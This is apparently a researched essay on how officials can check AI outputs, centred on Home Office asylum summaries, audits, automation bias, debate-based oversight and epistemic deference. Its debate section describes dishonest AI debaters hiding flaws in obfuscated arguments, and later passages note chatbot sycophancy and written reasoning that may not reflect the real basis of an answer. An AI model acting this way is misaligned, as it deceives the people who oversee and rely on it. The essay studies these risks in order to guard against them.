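The Home Office also compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found them of similar quality. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because specialists had already screened the summaries that caseworkers used in the pilot. In April 2026 the department gave the tool to all its caseworkers without the screening, so the pilot had not tested the tool as they would use it.

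After the rollout, specialists checked only a sample of the summaries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a British non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, reports that the sample was 0.3% of those produced between April and July. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the figures as 203 summaries out of an estimated 70,000 cases. The department has not said how many summaries it produced, but the tool became operational only on 27 April, so the true number is probably lower than 70,000 and the share checked a little higher.

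Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them. The failure rate is therefore 22% by the first review and 15% by the second. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is only rough because the two groups of checkers used different criteria.

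### What a sample can show

The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, so critics are wrong to focus on the fact that only 0.3% of the summaries were checked. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, a 22% failure rate in the sample means a true rate between 17% and 28%, whether the tool produced 7,000 summaries or 70,000. That is enough to show that the department's own experts would reject many of the summaries.

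A small sample is much less use for finding errors that are rare but serious, such as a summary that leaves out torture. Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen summaries against their transcripts and finds no serious error. If the true rate were 1%, each summary would have a 99% chance of being free of serious error, and the chance of finding 300 such summaries in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

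A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of its summaries would still get through an audit of 300 summaries without a serious error about one time in 20. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* clean cases. For 300 cases that is 1%, or 700 people in 70,000. The auditor would need 3,000 clean summaries to lower this limit to one in a thousand.

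A large department has time for an audit of that size. Checking 300 summaries at 72 minutes each takes 360 hours, while saving 23 minutes on each of 70,000 cases frees nearly 27,000 hours. Even 3,000 checks would use only about 13% of the time saved, so lack of time does not justify the Home Office stopping at 203. A council with 500 cases would save only about 190 hours in all, so it could not justify a 360-hour audit.

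The department can use an audit to measure how good the tool is, but the audit does little for the people whose summaries nobody checked. If 15% of 70,000 summaries were unfit for use, the specialists' second review would have caught 30 of the 10,500 unfit summaries.

### Omissions

A checker can often spot a false statement in a summary by looking for the passage it came from. Even this was slow with the pilot version of the tool, which gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left them out to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said this was why it saved them little time. However, references would not help anyone find an omission, because there would be no reference for a fact the summary left out.

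The department's marking form gives omissions little weight. Illingworth quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail it. A specialist who noticed that a summary had left out the central event of the claim might well judge it not useful, but a summary can omit an important detail and still be useful for orientation.

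The asylum seeker is the one person who could check a summary quickly, because he knows what he said. With an interpreter, he could probably go through two pages in a few minutes. The Home Office neither shows him the summary nor tells him that it exists. He has an interest in the outcome and might ask for changes that the interview doesn't support, but the caseworker could settle that by checking the transcript, and he could point her to the right page. Letting claimants correct their summaries would find more omissions for less money than any other check.

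Having a second program compare every summary with its transcript could also cut the cost. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best automated grader of open-ended answers did as well as a small group of non-experts, using a tiny fraction of the time and money. A similar grader could help specialists decide which summaries to read first. But its results would also need checking, and two language models may overlook the same fact for the same reason.

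The policy search tool is easier to check, because a caseworker who doubts an answer can open the policy note. In the pilot it saved an average of 37 minutes a case, and 79% of the 39 people who answered the survey were confident that it represented the notes accurately. To assess accuracy, the pilot measured only this confidence, and nobody counted the wrong answers. In April 2026 a minister said that experts were still testing the tool, but according to EIN the testing had stopped by August. Testing would be easy to resume. The department logs every question, according to another minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, so an auditor could draw old questions at random and look up the answers.

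### The legal opinion and the department's defence

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers. The barristers found that caseworkers could not trace a summary back to the transcript, and they found no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to consider all the original material. They argued that the Home Office has a heightened duty to enquire into how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions. A caseworker who relied on a summary that left out something relevant could reach an unlawful decision without knowing it. The barristers also thought that failing to tell asylum seekers about the tools was likely to be unlawful. The opinion is an argument written for a campaign group, not a ruling, but a court would probably ask many of the same questions.

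The department says that people make the decisions. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers "are required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) also records him saying that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. In October a spokesperson said that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). At the time, the borders inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools.

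Illingworth sees a contradiction here, because the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces it. This goes a little too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a story reads the full version faster, and caseworkers in the pilot said they used the summary to refresh their memory and learn what the claim was about. But faster reading may also be less careful, and a caseworker who has just read a summary that omits the arrest may not be looking for one in the transcript. The pilot didn't measure whether people who read the summary first missed more of the transcript.

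Ministers' claims about efficiency also lack support so far. Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of initial asylum decisions per month had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Many other things affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

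The department's defence depends on human review, which experiments give reasons to doubt. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions supposedly from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

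| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These radiologists were all "humans in the loop", the phrase ministers use about the asylum tools. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Asylum caseworkers often have little experience. EIN reports that the borders inspector found 882 of them left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the job.

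Officials may not be especially inclined to trust machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people also follow bad advice from experts.

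The effort needed to correct errors affects how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's annotations of images. When participants had to correct the errors they reported, they accepted more wrong annotations. A caseworker with a target to meet has a similar reason to overlook errors.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together improved results where people were better at the task than the machine, and tended to worsen them where the machine was better. This should favour human review of asylum summaries, provided that caseworkers read the transcript properly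 and, when they do, understand it better than GPT-4o does.

Unlike the advice in most of these experiments, a summary makes no suggestion that the reader can reject. A radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with the advice, but a summary influences the decision through what it leaves out. Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a human signature on the final decision is therefore no remedy, because the tools shape what the human sees. Caseworkers in the pilot said that the summaries had not influenced them, but people are poor judges of what influences them and cannot report omissions they never noticed.

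In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the official overseeing it when it goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is justified and that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

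Green's demand for evidence seems right, though one could object that it asks more of algorithms than of the officials they assist, whose own oversight nobody tests. Human review does have some value even when it misses many errors, because a caseworker can notice that a summary describes the wrong person, and an applicant has someone to complain to. But the evidence would be easy to gather in this case. The Home Office could take 100 old interviews, remove one important fact from each summary, and give the files to caseworkers who don't know which fact is missing. The share of missing facts that turn up in their draft decisions would directly measure whether human review works. The pilot couldn't measure this because specialists had removed the bad summaries.

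### Proofs that nobody has to follow

People can trust some mathematical outputs without following them. A proof written in the language Lean is detailed enough for a small program, the kernel, to test each step against fixed rules. The kernel will reject a proof if one step is wrong, even if the proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines that no human will ever read. The test is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not the author was honest.

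Even when software has verified a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a program produces a Lean proof that is presented as proving Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code carelessly defines "prime" to include every odd number, the statement is trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean's kernel will accept the proof, since it correctly proves what the code states. The kernel can't check whether the code's definition of "prime" matches the intended one.

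This happened in a milder form with OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts spent several weeks on the proof. An early statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, says that they were concentrating on whether the definitions matched the standard ones. On 25 November the committee reported that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote their own stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

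Few theorems are checked by a committee. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean language, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. According to the post, readers should also run some tests before they rely on Lean code written by an AI system, and in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness, its guarantee against accepting a false proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, likewise warns that people still need to verify whether each formal statement matches the original.

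Reading a definition and a theorem still takes far less time than reading the proof, so *V* is tiny compared with *T*. Governments could use the same technique on software that applies fixed rules, such as a benefit calculation, and prove that the code always follows the rule. Lawyers would still have to judge whether the rule matches what Parliament intended. Universal Credit sometimes counted two monthly wages as one month's income, and such a proof could have missed this because the fault lay in the rule about which wages belong to which month.

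### Forecasts

Some outputs become easy to check with time. If a program predicts in September that a hospital has a 70% chance of running out of beds by January, the hospital will know in January whether it ran out, but it has to decide in September whether to hire more nurses.

One outcome is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, even once it is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a hospital will run out of beds scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Good forecasters often get bad scores, since three in ten of the events they rate at 70% should fail to happen. To tell a program whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the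 time, a tester needs well over a hundred such forecasts. Collecting that many might take a few months for questions about next week's admissions, but it would take centuries for general elections.

Testers would like to avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a program about events that have already happened. With a language model, this risks data leakage, meaning the model may have already seen the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) describes how leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. A model can also benefit from hindsight without having seen the answer, for example if the tester picks questions that seem interesting only because of how things turned out.

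A program's record on short-term forecasts is some evidence of how accurate its long-term ones will be, but the evidence gets weaker as the questions become less alike. If a program has predicted hospital admissions correctly for three winters, that is some reason to trust its forecast for the fourth. It is a much weaker reason to trust its forecast of the prison population in 2045, and officials who rely on that forecast will probably have left their posts before it can be checked.

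### Advice about options nobody has tried

Suppose a program advises a council to close its swimming pool and keep its library. The advice might depend on the pool's running costs, which anyone can look up in the accounts. It might depend on a prediction that most swimmers would use a private pool instead, which the council can check only by closing the pool. It might also depend on a claim that closing the library would leave many old people isolated, which the council can't check if it keeps the library. The advice also depends on a judgement that preventing isolation among the old matters more than teaching children to swim, and no later event could confirm or refute that judgement.

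If ten similar towns have closed libraries, a council can reduce its uncertainty about the effects by looking at what happened there. A government that wants to know whether a policy works can sometimes try it in places chosen at random. Both methods give an average effect for other places, and the council still has to guess the effect on its own town. Neither measures how much a swimming lesson is worth. An adviser could at least keep the parts separate, because a single recommendation with a confidence score doesn't show which part the confidence applies to. Officials could then check the costs, ask for evidence on the effects, and decide for themselves what matters most.

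Research planning raises some of the same difficulties. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models judge research proposals. The team had a language model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The team kept only comparisons on which researchers felt strongly confident and tended to agree, which left 92 pairs, and asked language models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% could reflect a true rate of about 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

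The labels are also opinions, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal in each pair would have taught us more. Baig and colleagues say that on the tasks that are hardest to verify "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". Even on pairs selected for agreement, they estimate that a researcher would disagree with the label almost a quarter of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had no web search and did little reasoning, so neither side gave a considered opinion. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but days of expert time on each pair would have made the test far more expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, had 24 human experts who each spent 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before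 starting a task.

Models have done better on a task with measurable results. Anthropic set AI agents to work on measurable failures in language models, such as deception, and the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. This may be partly because developers can train a model, millions of times over, on problems whose answers a computer can score. If so, models will tend to be most reliable where their answers are easy to check, and officials will have the least evidence about them on questions of policy. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

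### Letting two machines argue

A judge often cannot check a whole answer, so some researchers have looked for ways to direct the judge to the part that matters. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker system decide which one won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, because an opponent has to find only one false step.

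Two programs could help a caseworker check a summary of an asylum transcript, with one defending the summary and the other looking for omissions. If the second program flags an arrest that the claimant described on page 31, the caseworker can read that page and confirm the omission in a minute. Finding it without the program would normally mean reading the whole transcript.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% when they answered with no help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made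 the debaters more persuasive.

Later results were less striking. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Weak judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from quotations from the hidden text, in which case debate would be more useful for checking interview summaries than policy advice.

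Debate has also helped people judge contested public claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with differing prior beliefs to assess claims about Covid-19. Participants were more accurate after reading a debate between two AI systems than after consulting a single system, though the gain was smaller for those who were initially sceptical of the mainstream view.

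In all these experiments, the researchers needed to know the right answers to score the judges, but the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. On such questions, a dishonest debater might build an argument so long that everyone suspects a flaw but neither the opponent nor the judge can find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) have since designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. Their proof assumes that the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in how likely each step is, but arguments about economic policy often do.

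If two programs debated the council's choice between its pool and its library, one might point out a mistake in the accounts or cite a town where swimmers did not move to a private pool, and councillors could check either claim. The programs might then agree on the costs and likely effects but still disagree about whether the needs of children or pensioners should come first. A councillor who declared a winner at that point would be choosing between those priorities rather than checking a claim.

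## Whether a reliable machine deserves to be believed over one's own judgement

An official often has to choose between a program's answer and her own before anyone can check either. A benefits caseworker may believe a claim is sound although the tool has flagged it, and she has no time to investigate every such claim. If the tool has been right more often than she has, there is a simple argument for accepting its answer over her own. Philosophers first developed this argument about deferring to human experts. Most objections to it only weaken its conclusion, but it is hard to find out whether the tool has been right more often.

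### Authority, expertise and reliability

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained authority with the example of an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute ask her to decide it. She hears their reasons and makes a ruling, which then replaces those reasons. Raz called this pre-emption. If the loser kept acting on his own view of the dispute, asking her would have been pointless. Raz thought people normally have good reason to accept an authority if following it helps them act on their own reasons better than deciding for themselves would.

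In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* quotes her condition that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons", where *p* is the claim in question. On Zagzebski's view, the authority does what I would have done if I had spent the time learning the skills and studying the evidence.

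Popowicz distinguishes expertise, which is a quality someone has, from epistemic authority, which is a relation between two people. An astrologer can be an expert in astrology without giving anyone a reason to believe her forecasts. A newly qualified doctor has epistemic authority about rashes over most patients, but not over a senior dermatologist. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also use an expert without deferring to her. If a surveyor shows a buyer a crack and explains what caused it, the buyer may be able to judge the explanation for himself.

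Reliability is not enough for epistemic authority either. A program that is right 80% of the time has no authority over an official who is right 90% of the time. Even a program more accurate than the official would have none if nobody had measured its accuracy, because the official would have no reason to prefer its answers. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which the source must be much better placed on the subject at the time than the person relying on it, and that person must correctly believe that it can help.

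Epistemic authority is different from the right to command. A surgeon may know better than her patient that he needs an operation, but she can't perform it without his consent. Whether knowing better could ever entitle anyone to rule is a separate question.

### The track-record argument

Suppose a machine is right more often than an official on a certain kind of question. If she lets her own opinion change the machine's answer, she will be right less often than if she had accepted it. She ought to form her view in the way most likely to be right, so she should replace her answer with the machine's. Lange calls this the track-record argument and traces it to Raz and Zagzebski.

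Suppose a machine and an official each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim contains an error. The machine answers 90% correctly and the official 70%, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

They disagree on 340 questions, and the machine is right about 270 of these, or 79%. If the official always accepts its answer, she will be right 900 times. If she insists on her own answer in half of the disagreements, picked with no special insight, she will be right only 800 times. In general, if the machine is right with probability *m* and the official with probability *h*, the machine's share of correct answers when they disagree is

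*m*(1 − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *m*)],

which is more than half whenever *m* is greater than *h*.

The argument doesn't depend on their mistakes being independent. In this example, the machine is right in at least 75% of disagreements, however their mistakes overlap. The minimum occurs when the official is right about every question the machine gets wrong, because they then disagree on 400 questions and the machine is right about 300 of them. If she is wrong about all the questions the machine gets wrong, the machine is right whenever they disagree.

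However, the numbers don't justify discarding the official's opinion, which pre-emption seems to require. When she and the machine agree, they are right 630 times out of 660, or 95%. An official who knew only the machine's answer would be 90% confident in it every time, but one who also considered her own would be 95% confident when the two agreed and 79% confident when they differed. This would help her office choose which cases to investigate if it had time for only a few, because the machine is wrong in 21% of the disagreements and only 5% of the agreements.

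Popowicz defends Zagzebski with the usual reply. Suppose an authority is 78% sure of something and I lean the other way. If I mix the two opinions, I will be less sure than the authority, who is more likely than I am to have the right level of confidence. This is a good objection to splitting the difference, but the authority arrived at 78% without hearing my opinion. If my opinion carries any independent information, the best estimate uses both opinions and weights each by its track record. In the example, this would lower the official's confidence to 79% when she disagrees with the machine, and she would still accept its answer.

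How much the official's opinion adds depends on whether her mistakes are independent of the machine's. An immigration officer and a face-scanning program both judge a boy's age by his appearance, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the official is wrong whenever the machine is, they agree on 800 questions and are right about 700 of them, or 88%. Her agreement would then be no reason to trust the machine's answer more.

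### When the official should override the machine

The official's 70% is an average, and she may do much better on some cases than on others. In a well-known example from 1954 by the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, a benefits official might learn from a letter this morning that the lodger on a flagged claim has moved out. If nobody has entered the letter into the system, the tool's accuracy on ordinary claims is little guide to its accuracy on this one.

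Suppose that besides the 1,000 ordinary claims, the caseworker handles 50 on which she has information of this kind, and that she is right on 45 of them and the tool on 25. She gains 20 correct decisions by overriding the tool on those 50. But if she also overrides it on 100 of the ordinary disagreements because she feels sure of herself, she will be right on 21 of them instead of the 79 she would have got right by deferring. That loses her 58 correct decisions, almost three times what she gained.

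People seem to be bad at telling these situations apart. In a 1989 review, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suspected that bail judges made a similar mistake by treating irrelevant details as informative. A sensible rule would let officials override the machine if they can name a fact that justifies doing so and that the machine did not have. Their office could record these facts and later check whether the overrides were right.

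A layperson's own knowledge matters more in some fields than in others. Popowicz contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about an illness. A layperson has no evidence about quarks that Higgs lacks, but a patient knows where it hurts. A defender of pre-emption can say that the patient should tell the doctor and then defer. That works with a doctor, who can consider whatever the patient reports. Amsterdam's Smart Check used only 15 facts about each applicant, so a caseworker who knew something else could not enter it. A chatbot can accept the extra fact, but chatbots tend to go along with what users tell them, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the fact mattered.

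### Treating the machine's answer as one reason among others

Lange rejects pre-emption and proposes a "total evidence" view, on which a person adds the machine's output to her own reasons instead of replacing them with it. On this view, the person defers to the machine by default, but withholds or reconsiders her trust if the question lies outside the area in which the machine has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if an equally reliable person or machine disagrees, or if she has a reason that the machine plausibly did not consider.

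This is good practical advice, but it is closer to pre-emption than its name suggests. A caseworker who disagrees with the tool and has none of the four grounds must accept its answer, as Zagzebski would tell her to. Defenders of pre-emption can also accept that evidence against a source is a reason to stop deferring to it. The remaining disagreement is about her ordinary reasons, those already reflected in the tool's answer. The earlier example suggests that these should seldom change her answer but may change how sure she is of it. Jarczewski (2025), in *Making sense of epistemic authority*, asks what duties people would still have towards those who know better if pre-emption were false. In cases like this one, the caseworker would still have a duty to accept the tool's answer unless she could point to a specific reason against it.

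Lange also argues that three familiar objections to deferring to human authorities apply with more force to machines. One is that people may come to think of the authority as infallible. A user who knows a system usually succeeds, but can't see how it works, may assume it has already taken her reasons into account. Automation bias makes this worry realistic. It doesn't show that the track-record argument is wrong, but an office choosing a rule for its staff should consider how they will actually apply it.

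Another objection, which Lange takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is that someone who has put her own reasons aside may be unable to notice when an authority has become corrupt or mistaken. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, but Lange thinks machines lack such warning signs. This is less true of recent chatbots, which often write out their reasoning, although the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. A better reply is that the caseworker can defer on each claim while auditors in her office investigate a random sample. The auditors are more likely to spot a gradual decline than someone who sees one claim at a time.

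Lange also worries that experts who always defer will lose their skills, leaving nobody able to audit the machine. The total evidence view is supposed to prevent this by keeping them involved, but staff who defer in nearly every case may not get much practice. An office could have caseworkers decide a random tenth of claims before seeing the tool's answer. This would keep them in practice, and once investigators had checked those claims, the office would also have up-to-date estimates of *m* and *h*, which it needs to judge whether deference is justified.

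The last of the three objections is that pre-emption cuts people off from their own reasons. A doctor who adopts a machine's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it rests on gives up her own reasons without gaining new ones. According to Popowicz, Zagzebski answers that true beliefs matter more than beliefs that reflect all our reasons when we can't have both. That seems right for a caseworker sorting claims. But a patient often wants more from a doctor than a true statement about his illness. He may have to choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and he needs to understand his illness to make that choice.

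### Accuracy without understanding or responsibility

Some philosophers think a machine cannot be an epistemic authority, however accurate it is. Traditionally, an authority is a person who believes something and intends to pass it on, and most philosophers doubt that machines have beliefs or intentions. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald considers whether this rules machines out. But some systems resemble human authorities in that they do the same job for their users, are better placed to find the answer, and work in ways their users can't follow. Lange regards these similarities as a reason to drop the requirement that an authority have beliefs.

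Bell (2026) objects in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that revising the definitions does little to answer the important questions, such as which systems to rely on. Bell would keep the ordinary meanings and treat a machine as if it were a human witness where the comparison is useful. This seems more practical, since the caseworker's 79% would be the same whether or not the tool believed anything.

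In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. A person who uses such a system skilfully can form a "hybrid" with it that can be both an expert and an authority. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, the paper allows AI systems by themselves only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

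The track-record argument may hold even if machines lack expertise, because authority may depend only on who is better placed to answer. But understanding makes a source more trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions. A doctor who understands how a cream works can predict what it will do to a patient unlike any she has treated. If a program has only matched photographs to treatments, the main evidence about how it will do with such a patient is its record with other patients, who may not be similar enough. This is a good reason to use a machine that lacks understanding only in the conditions in which it has been tested. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that adding a person does not always help.

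Another objection, made by Mizrahi (2025) in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, is that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Part of the idea is that experts owe something to the people who rely on them. The interviewee in *Trusting Experts and Authorities (2025)* says that experts have a responsibility to be accurate and to show that they are, because laypeople will otherwise ignore them and lose the benefit of their knowledge.

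This goes too far as a general claim about belief. Nobody can hold whoever wrote a Victorian tide table responsible, but if the table has always been right, a sailor has good reason to believe it. Responsibility adds a motive for care, because an accountant who could lose her licence has reason to check her sums. That motive matters most when there is no track record, since it may then be the best evidence available. Mizrahi's argument is therefore strongest for the outputs that are hardest to check.

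People can still be responsible for what a machine produces. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing (2025)* argues that researchers who outsource work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes, and that they may sometimes share this responsibility with the designers. In Utah, where a company's program now prescribes acne treatments, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the program's outputs. This gives the company a motive to be careful that the program itself lacks.

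### How a layperson can tell whom to trust

None of these replies helps an official who doesn't know whether the machine is right 90% of the time or 60%. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other qualified people think of them, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

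A machine's arguments are a poor guide to its reliability, because a chatbot can defend a false answer fluently. Agreement between sources is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion if they would agree with him whatever he said. Agreement between language models that learned from much the same text may similarly add little. Lange suggests that machines may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work free of social and economic pressure. But the companies that sell them are under that pressure, and they often choose which test results to publish. A regulator's approval is better evidence if the regulator has tested the machine or looked closely at somebody else's tests.

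That leaves the track record, which Goldman thought could help even people who know nothing about the subject. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will happen, but can go outside that day and look. A machine's record is in some ways easier to establish than a person's, since testers can run the machine on thousands of old cases in an afternoon. But the record can go out of date overnight if the supplier replaces the program with a new version.

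A track record requires ground truth, so a program can have one only on questions that somebody was able to check. Suppose a program answers 1,000 questions, of which 800 can be checked, and gets 760 of those 800 right, or 95%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anything from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the other 200 it got right. To narrow that range, an official has to assume something about how the unchecked questions are related to the checked ones.

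If the only reason nobody checked the 200 was lack of time, and someone chose the 800 at random, she can expect about the same accuracy on both. If the facts about the 200 are hidden, as they are for asylum seekers without papers, those cases may well be harder than the ones with records. And if the 200 questions are about whether a council should put children before pensioners, she can learn very little from the program's record on matters of fact, because an adviser can be excellent at arithmetic and still have priorities she rejects.

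Even when answers can be checked, a good record may cover fewer questions than it seems to. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that laypeople face an extra difficulty in finding authorities, because the scope of authority is much more fine-grained than that of expertise. Someone may be an expert in a whole field but have authority on only some of its questions. Similarly, a program that did well in a test on "skin conditions" may have authority only on mild acne if nearly all the patients in the test had it.

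### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is letting a company build such a record on real patients. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of an app that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. They check in every week, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the pilot covers only adults, excludes severe acne, and lets the program choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

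In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the program issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. Accounts differ on whether this stage ends at the 500th patient or covers about 500 more. In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

The company says it tested the program on more than 10,000 cases, and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If that figure is right, the physician can expect to reject about four of the first 100 prescriptions. If he rejects exactly four, the true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 90% to 99%. After 500 more patients, the estimate would be much more precise. But the first 100 are enough to tell whether the program often makes bad choices, and the risk to them is small because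 the physician reviews each prescription before anyone receives it.

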